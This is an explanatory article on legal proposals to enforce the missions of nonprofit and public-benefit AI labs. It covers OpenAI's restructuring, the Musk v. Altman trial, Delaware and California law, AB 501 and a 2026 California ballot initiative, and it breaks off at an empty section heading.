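# Binding missions, pay caps and founder restrictions for nonprofit and public-benefit AI labs

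## Nonprofits, public-benefit corporations and the three proposed rules

Binding missions, pay caps and founder restrictions are rules that critics of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have proposed for AI developers, or "labs", whose legal form commits them to some purpose besides making money for investors. Such a lab may be a nonprofit or a public-benefit corporation (PBC), which can pay its investors but whose directors must also weigh a public benefit named in its founding document. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a charity and is now a PBC that a charity controls. The proposals deal mostly with American law because OpenAI and Anthropic, the other large lab in this group, are both American.

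### Companies, nonprofits and PBCs

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, which oversees the business with the aim of maximising shareholder value. Shareholders who think the directors are failing at this can vote them out or sue, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review's survey of AI law. But under the "business judgment rule", courts do not second-guess decisions that directors make with care and without a conflict of interest, so an ordinary board can usually spend money on safety or on the wider community, though it has no duty to do so.

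A nonprofit has no shareholders. It may charge for its services, run a surplus and pay its staff, but it may not distribute the surplus to the people who control the organization. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann named this ban the nondistribution constraint in 1980 and used it to explain why nonprofits exist. He argued that people often cannot judge the quality of what they are paying for, so they put more trust in a supplier whose managers cannot keep the savings from doing a bad job. *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) objects that applicants can now learn plenty about colleges from university rankings, while dentists mostly run for profit even though their patients know very little about the quality of the work. Hansmann's theory still seems to fit AI labs fairly well. A donor or recruit in 2015 had almost no way to check how a lab would handle a powerful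 technology ten years later, but the nonprofit form offered some assurance.

Most of the nonprofits relevant here are charities, which exist for a public purpose and can obtain tax exemption. California's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities* explains that the law treats a charitable corporation's assets as irrevocably dedicated to charitable purposes. The board may dissolve the organisation but must then pass its assets to another nonprofit with the same or similar purposes.

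A charity has no owners to complain when something goes wrong, so the state attorney general, the state's chief law officer, is responsible for guarding its assets. California Government Code *Section 12598* (2024) gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charities' assets, and lets the office recover its legal costs from defendants in enforcement cases. The office also keeps a public register of charities' yearly financial reports, according to the California Attorney General's *Charities* page. The register listed about 135,000 charities when the guide came out, with total assets of roughly $900 billion in 2017. ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* (2024) describes attorneys general as too busy and short-staffed to police them.

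A PBC has shareholders and is "still a for-profit corporation," as Professor Dammann of the University of Texas put it in Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*, so the nondistribution constraint does not apply to it. Delaware, the legal home of about two-thirds of the largest American companies, added the form to its law in 2013. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the company must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Its board must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. The statute does not rank these. At least every two years, the company must report to its shareholders on how it has promoted the benefit, but it need not show the report to anyone else unless its charter or bylaws require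 it. Lawyers have serious doubts about how firmly the balancing duty binds directors.

The public benefit corporations (PBCs) in the AI industry are the Delaware kind, which is for-profit. In California, a "public benefit corporation" is a nonprofit, the most common kind of charity in the state. California calls the for-profit form a "benefit corporation". A "B Corp" is a company certified by a nonprofit called B Lab, and the certification has no legal force.

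### Why training a frontier model costs money first

The model behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers. In deep learning, the technique behind all the leading systems, engineers design a flexible structure and let data shape it instead of writing the rules by hand, as OpenAI (2015) explained in its founding announcement. To train a language model, a computer has it predict what comes next in a passage of text, measures how far the prediction missed, and adjusts the numbers so that the next miss will be slightly smaller. It repeats this across enormous quantities of text, using many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Developers then train the model further on people's judgements of its answers and on tasks with checkable results, such as programming.

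A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time and one of the most expensive to train, because capability has tended to rise with the amount of computing used. OpenAI (2019) said it was growing much faster than its founders had planned because the most dramatic systems used the most computational power, and it would need to spend heavily on computing and staff.

A lab does nearly all of this spending before its first sale. It has to pay for chips, electricity, researchers, failed experiments and safety tests, and half a training run is worth very little. Income from an existing model can help pay for the next one, though every answer the model gives uses more computing. A lab needs outside money to build its first model, and an ordinary company or a PBC can raise it by selling shares. A nonprofit cannot, because the nondistribution constraint forbids it from selling a claim on its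 surplus. It has to rely on gifts, grants, loans and its own earnings, or set up a subsidiary that can take investors.

### How OpenAI changed its form

In December 2015, OpenAI's founders announced a nonprofit research company that would work for humanity's benefit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors including Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. They said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish, and promised to share any patents with the world. An early OpenAI web page described the lab's 60 researchers and engineers as dedicated to the mission "regardless of the opportunities for selfish gain".

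Frazier (2025) recounts in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* that by 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided donations were a poor way to pay for frontier models. In March of that year they created OpenAI LP, a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit, and called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed multiple of what they put in (100 times for the first investors), and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Everyone who invested or took a job signed an agreement that the mission came first, even at the expense of their own stake.

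Late in 2024 OpenAI proposed something more drastic. The subsidiary would become a PBC, and the nonprofit would give up its absolute control and keep only the influence that came with its shares. AI researchers, academics and former employees protested in open letters to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In May 2025, after talks with both officials, the board announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The profit cap went anyway. It had made sense when a single lab seemed likely to dominate, Altman told employees in a letter that OpenAI (2025) published, and did not "in a world of many great AGI companies". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.)

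OpenAI adopted its present structure on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, both with the same stated mission. In the restructuring agreements, OpenAI made commitments to the two attorneys general so that they would not oppose the change. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. When the deal closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the Group, Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors owned the rest. All of these owners now hold ordinary stock, with no ceiling on its value. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

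The Foundation's power over the board comes from a special class of share, so it could sell its whole 26% stake and still choose the directors, as Orson Aguilar and Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. They were campaigning for fuller disclosure before OpenAI sells shares to the public. The company had filed preliminary paperwork for that sale the month before, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). The Foundation entered 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with holdings of about $167 billion, which made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays these figures from a tax filing that the New York Times obtained.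 Almost all of the $167 billion is equity in OpenAI Group or rights to more of it, so the charity's wealth depends on the company's valuation.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a PBC with no parent charity. Its stated public benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to protect that purpose, has the power to elect a majority of the board. It is less clear whether Elon Musk's xAI is a PBC. OpenAI listed it as one in May 2025, but a competitor's passing remark is weak evidence of xAI's status then, and that status may have changed since. Google and Meta also train large models, but they are ordinary companies, so rules for mission-bound labs would not apply to them.

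### Mission drift

Mission drift is the gradual movement of an organisation away from its announced purpose, usually towards whatever brings in money. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for one way it happens in companies with many small shareholders. Suppose a company keeps its factories clean at some cost to profit, and a bidder who plans to run them dirty offers the shareholders a higher price. Each shareholder owns too little to decide the outcome, so none feels very responsible for it, and they sell. Directors who expect such a bid make the factories dirty themselves to keep control.

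Labs have tried to limit commercial pressure by shielding their boards from shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that this is not enough, because the pressure can come just as well from employees who own equity and from the large technology companies that supply computing power. Its main example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit board, which had full legal control, dismissed Altman as chief executive. Employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were on their way out. The episode is good evidence that legal control can give way under commercial pressure. It is harder to tell whether the mission suffered, because that depends on whether the board was right to dismiss him.

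*The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, by Eldar and Ørberg, distinguishes two reasons a nonprofit might control a company. Some nonprofits, such as the foundations behind Novo Nordisk and Rolex, want income from the company's profits, which may never reach the charitable cause. Others want the business itself to serve the mission, and the danger is that outside investors will pull it away. OpenAI belonged to the second group before 2025. Eldar and Ørberg read its restructuring as a shift towards the Novo Nordisk model, with the Foundation spending its share of the gains on health research and on making society more resilient to AI. If they are right, the Foundation could give generously while the company still drifts from its mission in the way OpenAI's founders feared. According to *An Open Letter*, published by the critics at Not For Private Gain, the founders worried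 about what would happen if a company with ordinary profit motives developed AGI.

The complaint is stronger against a lab that began as a charity. Such a lab collected donations that the donors cannot get back, hired people who believed in its purpose, and enjoyed public trust that an ordinary start-up would have had to earn. If it then behaves like any other company, it has broken the terms on which it obtained these things. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by campaigners of the first year under the new structure, argues that this has already happened and attributes much of it to two boards with almost the same members. OpenAI rejects the charge. Its chair, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the mission was unchanged and that the company's success would pay for the Foundation's work. A change of legal form does not prove that a lab has drifted from its mission, and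 a lab might need a new form to pursue an old purpose. But OpenAI's own leaders decided to give up some of the promises of 2015, above all that the lab would be free from any need to produce a financial return.

The three proposed rules would take some of those decisions out of the leaders' hands. A binding mission would make the lab's stated purpose legally enforceable, so a court could stop the lab from abandoning it. A pay cap would set a fixed legal limit on executive pay. A founder restriction would limit a founder's freedom to start, own or run a business that competes with the lab. The main objection to all three is that investors and skilled staff would go elsewhere, and the labs could no longer pay to train frontier models.

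## What makes a mission legally binding

OpenAI and Anthropic already have their missions in legal documents, so a proposal to make those missions binding is really a proposal to make them more binding than they are. How binding a mission is depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Where is the commitment written?
2. Does it outrank investors' returns, or do directors only have to balance the two?
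3. Who may sue if the lab breaks it? (Lawyers call the right to bring a particular claim "standing".)
4. Who may change it, and how?
5. What can a court order?

A bad answer to any one of these questions can undo good answers to the rest. For example, if the directors can rewrite the mission by an ordinary vote, current wording that firmly ranks it above profit gives little protection.

### Websites, purpose clauses, contracts and statutes

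A mission statement on a website is the weakest kind of commitment. Management can easily rewrite it, and nobody can sue the company merely for abandoning it. An investor or customer whom the statement misled might have a claim for fraud or false advertising, but winning would not force the company to return to its mission.

A purpose clause is stronger because it limits what a charity's directors may do with its assets. It sits in the certificate of incorporation, the document that founders file with the state to create a corporation. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, calls a nonprofit's purpose a binding commitment to the public. The clause she quoted from the certificate of OpenAI's nonprofit in 2025 gives its purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". It also promises to distribute the resulting technology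 for the public benefit "when applicable". According to the court order in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman*, the founders had said in 2015 that the lab would seek to "open source" its technology, which means letting anyone have it and build on it. The later promise to distribute the technology is much easier to keep, because selling subscriptions is one way to distribute it.

A contract binds the people who sign it, and usually only they can enforce it. OpenAI's agreements with its early investors told them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and said the company had no obligation to make a profit. An investor who sued for higher returns would have lost under those terms, but the terms gave the public no rights, and the accompanying profit cap ended in 2025. A contract can also give a lab a reason to depart from its mission. When OpenAI raised $40 billion in April 2025, Chan Loui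 notes, it agreed that it might have to return $20 billion if it had not restructured its for-profit subsidiary by the end of the year. OpenAI faced no similar penalty for departing from its mission.

Only a legislature can change a statute. It can also choose who enforces the statute, and some current proposals would create a new public body to do this. The existing statutes on charities and public benefit corporations set terms for a whole class of organisation and leave each lab to write its own purpose.

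### Charities

An important Delaware case on what a charity's directors owe to its purpose came out of a family quarrel. Fred M. Kirby set up a charitable foundation in 1931, and his grandson Fred later became its only "member", the person entitled to choose the directors. In 1984 the younger Fred secretly made his wife and four children members too. His brother and two sisters, who were directors, found out and tried to take over the membership by amending the bylaws. Fred's side of the family then voted them off the board. They sued, and Delaware's attorney general joined the case on behalf of the public.

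In *Oberly v. Kirby* (Walsh, 1991), the Delaware Supreme Court wrote that the people who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is outside the charity's legal powers. But the court also wrote that judges cannot second-guess the wisdom of a charity's decisions if those decisions are valid on their face, just as they cannot with a company's.

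Fred won. The court accepted that he had entrenched his family's control and hidden what he was doing, but found no harm to the foundation's charitable work. It also approved a deal in which the foundation swapped its shares in a company he chaired for American Express stock, because the terms were fair. It struck down only the siblings' bylaw amendment, which contradicted the certificate's plain wording about who could elect members.

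A charity's mission comes before financial returns because the charity has no owners whose returns the directors could weigh against it. The directors still have wide discretion over how to serve the mission.

The attorney general or a director can sue to protect a charity. Members of the public generally cannot, because courts want to spare charities from harassing lawsuits. In 1964, however, California's Supreme Court allowed people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust to sue, partly because it saw practical problems in leaving all enforcement to the attorney general. Donors' right to sue is less settled. In 2005 a California appeal court let a donor sue over an endowed chair in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, which had taken the money and failed to hire anyone qualified. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not give the donor this kind of claim, but a gift for a specific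 purpose, such as medical research, can create a charitable trust, which requires the charity to use the money only for that purpose.

Lawyers disagree about how easily a charity can change its purpose. Chan Loui thinks a charity needs a court's permission to redirect assets it already holds, and that the attorney general must take part in the case. Under a doctrine called cy pres, the charity has to show that its purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and the new purpose must be close to the old one. Katz (2005), in *Mission Accountability in Charitable Corporations*, quotes a much looser rule, which lets a charity organised as a corporation spend its existing assets on either its old purpose or its amended one, unless a donor has restricted the gift. A board could then amend the purpose first and spend the existing assets on the new one. Katz concedes that the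 idea of holding a charity to its mission can look empty when the charity has no members or donors.

OpenAI's plan of late 2024, which would have ended the nonprofit's control, raised this question. Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz argued in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025) that "impracticable" was the only ground OpenAI could try. They doubted it would succeed, because investors' dislike of nonprofit control did not stop the charity from protecting humanity, and its purpose had never been to win a race. OpenAI appeared to argue that the nonprofit would change only its activities, since it would still benefit humanity by giving money away. Chan Loui thought this argument plausible for a charity with a general purpose, but not for one whose main job was to control a company. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025, which left the question open.

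When a charity's directors break their duty, a court can cancel a transaction, remove the directors or make them repay what the charity has lost. Any money recovered goes to the charity, so a person who sues on its behalf may spend a lot on lawyers and receive nothing.

### Delaware PBCs

Under the Delaware Code, a PBC's directors can easily satisfy their balancing duty. They satisfy it if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and did not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock counts as a conflict only where it would in an ordinary company, so directors whose wealth depends on a product can normally vote on whether to release it.

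Directors who fail this test face little risk of paying damages themselves. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance does not count as having acted in bad faith or disloyally. These are the main kinds of misconduct for which a Delaware company cannot excuse its directors from paying damages. A court could still block the decision itself.

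The people the public benefit is supposed to help cannot sue, because under the statute directors owe them no duty on account of that benefit. Only shareholders who own at least 2% of the company, alone or together, can sue. At the $852 billion value reported in AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), 2% of OpenAI is worth about $17 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft own far more than that, as does Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who revealed in court that his stake was worth about $30 billion. If the company lists on a national stock exchange, $2 million of stock will be enough, which a pension fund or a rich critic could easily hold. Shareholders would normally need to have owned shares when the directors made the decision, because such suits are usually brought on the company's behalf.

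Chan Loui describes a typical PBC as accountable only to its own board for whether and how it serves the public. That is slightly too strong, because large shareholders can sue, but those shareholders also have the most to gain from higher profits.

Shareholders can also vote to drop the PBC form. Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required the approval of two-thirds of the voting stock for an ordinary company to become a PBC, and Delaware required the same vote to leave. The legislature removed both rules in 2020. Under the general procedure for amending a certificate, which now applies, the board proposes the change and the holders of a majority of the voting stock approve it, unless the company's certificate requires a larger vote. The same majority could keep the form but rewrite the company's stated public benefit. Delaware still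 forbids a nonprofit corporation to merge with a PBC, so a charity cannot shed its obligations that way.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab has finished a model that it expects to earn $2 billion in its first six months. In one safety test, the model gave useful help with making a dangerous virus. Two repeats of the test found nothing, and the safety staff want four more months to find out which result to believe. The directors must decide whether to release the model now or wait.

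In an ordinary company, the directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders. *Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss* (Laster, 2024) repeated this standard formula in a Delaware case against Meta. Directors deciding whether to release a risky AI model could release it, or they could wait if they thought a disaster would be bad for business. A shareholder who sued over either decision would probably lose.

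The directors of a PBC must consider the danger to the public as well as the $2 billion, but the statute does not specify how much weight to give the danger. If they read the test results, take advice and discuss the matter properly, they can release the model or hold it back. Shareholders with enough stock could challenge either choice, but again would be unlikely to succeed. Neither the staff who ran the tests nor the people the virus might kill could sue. The PBC form therefore gives directors good protection if they choose to be careful, but does little to require it.

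A charity's directors may count the $2 billion in favor of release only if the money would serve the charity's purpose, for instance by paying for safety research. If they honestly conclude that people will be better off with the model now, they can release it, and *Oberly v. Kirby* suggests that a court would leave the decision alone. Their position would be much weaker if they released it to meet a revenue target after their own staff had warned them of a specific danger, since that looks like a palpable threat to the charity's goals. The attorney general or a dissenting director could ask a court to stop the release, and a donor might be able to if the gift came with a condition about safety testing. All of them would have to hear about the dispute in time, and the attorney general and the donors would probably depend on an insider to tell them.

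The case could be much simpler if a statute or a contract with a large customer barred the lab from releasing any model until an outside tester had investigated every failed test. The court would then only need to decide whether the tester had done the work. The customer could enforce the contract, and the officials named in the statute could enforce the statute.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was the most prominent attempt so far by a donor to hold an AI lab to its mission. Musk gave the nonprofit about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including the rent on its offices. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a federal court in California. He argued that he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source, and that this created a charitable trust. He claimed that they had broken the trust and unjustly enriched themselves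 by moving the business into a for-profit company, and he accused Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, of helping them. According to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, he wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure unwound. He also asked the court to remove Altman from the board.

Musk's evidence for the conditions came largely from emails and text messages. In September 2017 he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others made a firm commitment to remain a nonprofit, and Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. That November, Brockman wrote in private notes that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from" Musk. But Musk himself had proposed attaching OpenAI to his company Tesla, and he did not reply when Altman sent him the draft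 terms of the new for-profit company in August 2018.

In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. She wrote that whether a trust existed was "a toss-up", in a ruling quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Fortune (2025) reported that she had strongly indicated she would be inclined to stop the conversion if a trust did exist.

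Her order of January 2026, which sent the case to trial, was more helpful to donors. OpenAI argued that only people with a special interest could sue, and that a donor did not have one. She disagreed, citing the UCLA case and what she called the modern trend in the law. OpenAI also pointed out that Musk had paid through donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants after giving up ownership of the money. She held that he could still sue, because otherwise a large share of charitable trusts would become much harder to enforce. She also rejected the idea that a donor's condition must add something to what the charity already does. Future donors can cite all of these points, but they are one federal trial judge's reading of California law, and other courts do not have to follow it.

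The trial began in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. The nine jurors were advisory, so the judge could have ignored their verdict. They first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. The limit for claiming breach of charitable trust was three years, so his claim would be too late if he had known of the breach, or should have known, before August 2021. OpenAI's lawyers pointed to 2017, when his regular donations stopped, and to 2019, when OpenAI announced the for-profit company. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023.

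On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury unanimously found that both claims against OpenAI had been filed too late. An expert witness for Musk was telling the judge that $134 billion of OpenAI's value came from Musk's donations when the clerk interrupted to announce the verdict, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

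Nobody decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken it. The jury also did not reach OpenAI's argument that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "a substantive one", saying it meant Musk had held the claims back to use against a competitor. The jurors rejected Musk's account of when he knew but made no finding about why he had waited.

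Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date on which he knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and appeal courts rarely overturn factual findings supported by good evidence. If he won, the likely result would be another trial, so a ruling that OpenAI had broken its mission would still be a long way off.

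The time limit for a donor's claim starts only when the donor discovers the problem or should have discovered it, so successful secrecy would have helped Musk's case. The ruling also does not stop the attorney general, who was not a party and has ten years under California law to bring such a claim. Musk was therefore unfair to the ruling when he complained, in a post quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the judge had created a "free license to loot charities" for anyone who keeps quiet for a few years.

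The time limit for suing is still a serious problem for donors when a lab changes gradually. If a donor had sued when OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, OpenAI would have replied that the nonprofit was still in control and the mission still came first. But by the time the change was unmistakable, it might be too late to sue.

Donors are also an odd group to rely on. Few can afford a case like this one, and Musk, who brought it, had founded a competing for-profit AI company, xAI, the year before he sued. Gonzalez Rogers called the trial "a gigantic irony" for that reason. A donor who wants a promise to last would do better to sign a gift agreement that sets out the conditions, requires regular reports from the lab, and names a person who can enforce it.

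### Can a court apply "benefit all of humanity"?

Even if somebody with standing sues in time, the judge may have to decide whether a lab has failed to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it is hard to see how. Almost any release of a powerful model will help some people and harm others. A board could sincerely defend a quick release because it gives people a useful tool, or a delay because it prevents accidents. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that its nonprofit held a stake worth roughly $200 billion, which made it one of the best-funded charities in the world. That money could do enormous good even if the company behaved exactly like any other.

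Charity law answers part of this objection, because courts accept very broad charitable purposes. The Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a summary of American law that judges often follow, allows any purpose of enough benefit to the community and sets no fixed standard for what that is. So "benefit all of humanity" is a valid purpose, but a valid purpose can still be almost impossible to violate. The Kirby foundation existed for religious, charitable, scientific, literary and educational purposes, and it is hard to think of an honest grant outside them. The donor to UCLA had a much easier case to prove because the chair was empty.

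Musk's case would not have settled the matter even if the jury had reached the merits. He relied on conditions about nonprofit status and open source, which a court can check fairly easily. Judge Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence about AI safety and told them the trial was not about whether AI damages humanity.

People who want enforceable missions can reply that the law should impose narrower duties. A court can find out whether a lab completed a test before release, whether the board saw the results, and whether an outside expert approved them. A PBC's regular report to its shareholders must already state the board's public-benefit objectives and its standards for measuring progress. But the board chooses those standards and can choose easy ones, so a stricter law could have someone else write them.

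Another narrow duty would forbid directors to consider profit when they decide a question of safety. OpenAI accepted roughly this rule in its restructuring agreements. In the virus example, the judge would have to decide whether the $2 billion had influenced the board's decision, but not whether the model was really dangerous. Courts routinely examine motives, and the evidence here would be the board's minutes, emails and testimony.

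Directors could learn not to mention money in the minutes. Narrow duties also cover only the dangers their drafters foresaw, and a lab could obey every safety rule while keeping nearly all the gains from AGI for its investors. A broad purpose clause still helps in flagrant cases, and it matters a great deal when a charity wants to change its form and has to account for its assets. For a lab's ordinary decisions, such as when to release a model, a short list of specific duties would give a court much clearer standards to apply.

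## Bills and ballot measures to enforce AI labs' missions

Imposing firmer duties on AI labs than charity law and PBC law do would require a new statute. California is the obvious place to seek one because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters there, and its citizens can write a statute and put it to the voters if they collect enough signatures. In 2025, a state legislator tried to ban conversions like the one OpenAI was planning. At the end of that year, two private citizens filed three ballot measures that would create new public bodies to supervise AI labs.

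### AB 501

Diane Papan, a Democrat in the state assembly, introduced AB 501 in February 2025 as a minor bill about who has to sign a nonprofit's founding papers. On 24 March she replaced its text with a ban on conversions by "startup venture capital nonprofits". The new text did not name OpenAI, as Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025) pointed out, but the definition fitted OpenAI closely. Under the March version, which appears in CalMatters' *AB 501*, the ban applied to any charity that met at least three of these conditions within ten years:

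- It took in $100 million or more over five years.
- It controlled a for-profit company that had raised more than $1 billion, or in which another business held a stake.
- Its current or former officers, directors or employees had received or been promised equity in that company.
- Most of its directors left within 12 months.
- It paid its officers, directors and key employees more than $5 million in a year.
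- Pay made up more than 75% of its spending in a year.

The condition about departing directors looks like a reference to OpenAI's upheaval of November 2023. The two pay conditions were not caps. A charity could pay its leaders $6 million without breaking any rule, but the payment would count towards bringing the charity under the ban.

A charity that met the definition could not become a wholly or partly for-profit entity, including a PBC, or transfer more than $100 million of assets to a for-profit company within five years. The bill had no procedure for asking permission. It also counted a licence as a transfer and treated the charity's own subsidiaries as outside buyers, so a large nonprofit lab could not have licensed its best model to a subsidiary that would sell it. The bill would therefore have blocked OpenAI's planned conversion and also stopped new labs from copying the structure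 OpenAI adopted in 2019, when the nonprofit was still firmly in charge.

The ban lasted ten days, until Papan replaced the bill's text again on 3 April, this time with a rule about where a creditor must post notices before auctioning an aircraft. Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025) reported that she made the change without announcing it. Supporters who had been gathering signatures for an open letter added a postscript expressing their shock, according to *New Bill AB 501 to Prevent OpenAI’s Non-profit Conversion*. In 2026 Papan rewrote the bill once more to address false debt claims filed to harass public officials. The governor signed that version on 27 September, so AB 501 is now law but has nothing to do with nonprofits.

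### Initiative 25-0032

Poornima Ramarao, the mother of the late OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji, filed Initiative 25-0032 on 1 December 2025. The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, whose members are anonymous, sponsored the campaign.

Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)* describes the first version, which would have applied to research nonprofits with assets above $1 billion. It would have given a new board, with a seat for a Nobel laureate, the power to reverse conversions made since the start of 2024. Ramarao's amended version of 5 January 2026 dropped the asset test and the power to reverse conversions. In her cover letter, she calls the measure the "California Charitable Assets Protection Act", but the text is titled "California Charitable Fraud Prevention Act".

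The measure needed 546,651 valid signatures to reach the ballot in November 2026. The average initiative campaign in California cost nearly $8.5 million in 2024, according to Ballotpedia (2025). In an open letter on its website, the Coalition asked Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Vitalik Buterin and Jeff Bezos for money. Musk and Zuckerberg both run AI labs that were never charities, so the measure would have burdened their competitor but not them. In March 2026 Ballotpedia still listed the measure as "pending official review" and gave no date for the start of signature-gathering. The state suggested handing in signatures by 17 April at the latest. It is unclear whether the measure got any further.

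#### Which organisations it covers

The measure would apply to charities that do research or create technology and then undergo a "conversion", and to the companies that receive their assets. A charity converts if it becomes a for-profit, transfers substantial assets to one, or sets up a structure in which it controls one. The measure would cover both OpenAI's Foundation and its operating company, but not Anthropic, which was never a charity.

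Without the $1 billion test, the definition could cover organizations well outside AI. A private research university, for example, is a charity that creates technology. If it licensed valuable patents to a start-up, a court might have to decide whether they were "substantial assets". Nothing in the definition excludes universities, though the drafters probably did not have them in mind.

#### How a public statement becomes a duty

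Under existing law, a mission statement on a website is not legally binding. The *California Charitable Fraud Prevention Act* (Ramarao, 2026) would change that by defining a lab's "public benefit commitments" to include its written public statements about using its technology for the public good. The definition also covers statements by the lab's predecessors, its appeals to donors, its founding documents and its promises to the attorney general. OpenAI's December 2015 announcement would therefore count as a public benefit commitment.

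A new California Charitable Trust Oversight Board would work out what these promises require in practice. Anyone could send it a proposal through a website, and the lab could send its own. The board would adopt the practical proposal that best served the promise, or combine several. If two were about equally good, it would have to prefer the lab's. It could not adopt an infeasible standard, but a lab could not prove a standard infeasible merely by showing that it would cost money or reduce profits. Each lab would need a certificate of compliance every year.

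This is a serious answer to the problem that a judge can hardly apply "benefit all of humanity". The board would translate the phrase into specific standards in advance, so a court would only have to decide whether the lab had met them. But the board would have enormous discretion. For labs that have promised to benefit humanity or the public, the text lists ten subjects for the board to consider, including physical safety, lost jobs, privacy, discrimination, the environment and concentrated power, and ending with anything else the mission needs. The board's standards must be reasonably necessary to fulfil the lab's own promises, but this limits the board little when the promise is to benefit everyone.

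The board would have seven members. The governor and the attorney general would each appoint two, and three other elected officials would appoint one each. They would choose mainly from a list of at least 30 people drawn up by academics, nonprofit lawyers and staff of technology safety organisations. At least five members would have to agree for the board to adopt a standard or revoke a certificate.

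#### Directors, pay and conflicts of interest

At least three-quarters of the directors of a nonprofit that controls a company would have to be independent of the company. A person would not count as independent if they had worked for the company in the past three years or if one of its executives had suggested their appointment. The same would apply to anyone who had a "material financial relationship" with the company, its officers, its directors or its large shareholders during those three years. Payments of more than $10,000 in any 12 months would create such a relationship, as would loans or a relative's job at the company.

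The $10,000 threshold applies only to payments and benefits. Shares have no minimum, so a director who owned a single share in the lab would not qualify. The rule also covers shares in the lab's important investors, suppliers and customers, which for OpenAI would include Microsoft. A retired professor with an ordinary pension fund might have trouble qualifying, because the text makes no exception for funds that hold shares in hundreds of companies.

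The nonprofit's board and the company's could share only one member, which would reduce the overlap between OpenAI's two boards. The nonprofit's directors would also have to put the mission ahead of the company and its shareholders. The company's directors would keep the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance the mission with shareholders' interests, but the nonprofit would have to remove any who disregarded the mission.

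The measure has no pay cap, so the company's executives may earn any amount. An independent director may accept "reasonable" pay from the company for serving on the nonprofit's board if the oversight board or a court approves it. The only other rule on pay is that a nonprofit director who breaches the duty to the mission must give back everything the nonprofit or the company paid them during the breach. The director would also owe damages, which the company could not pay on their behalf. It might be hard to recruit good directors for a job with modest pay and unlimited personal liability.

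Founders could still start or own a competing business. If the lab had promised to prevent concentrations of power, the oversight board could limit one person's authority over powerful technology, but this would restrict founders only inside the lab.

#### Changes that need a judge's approval

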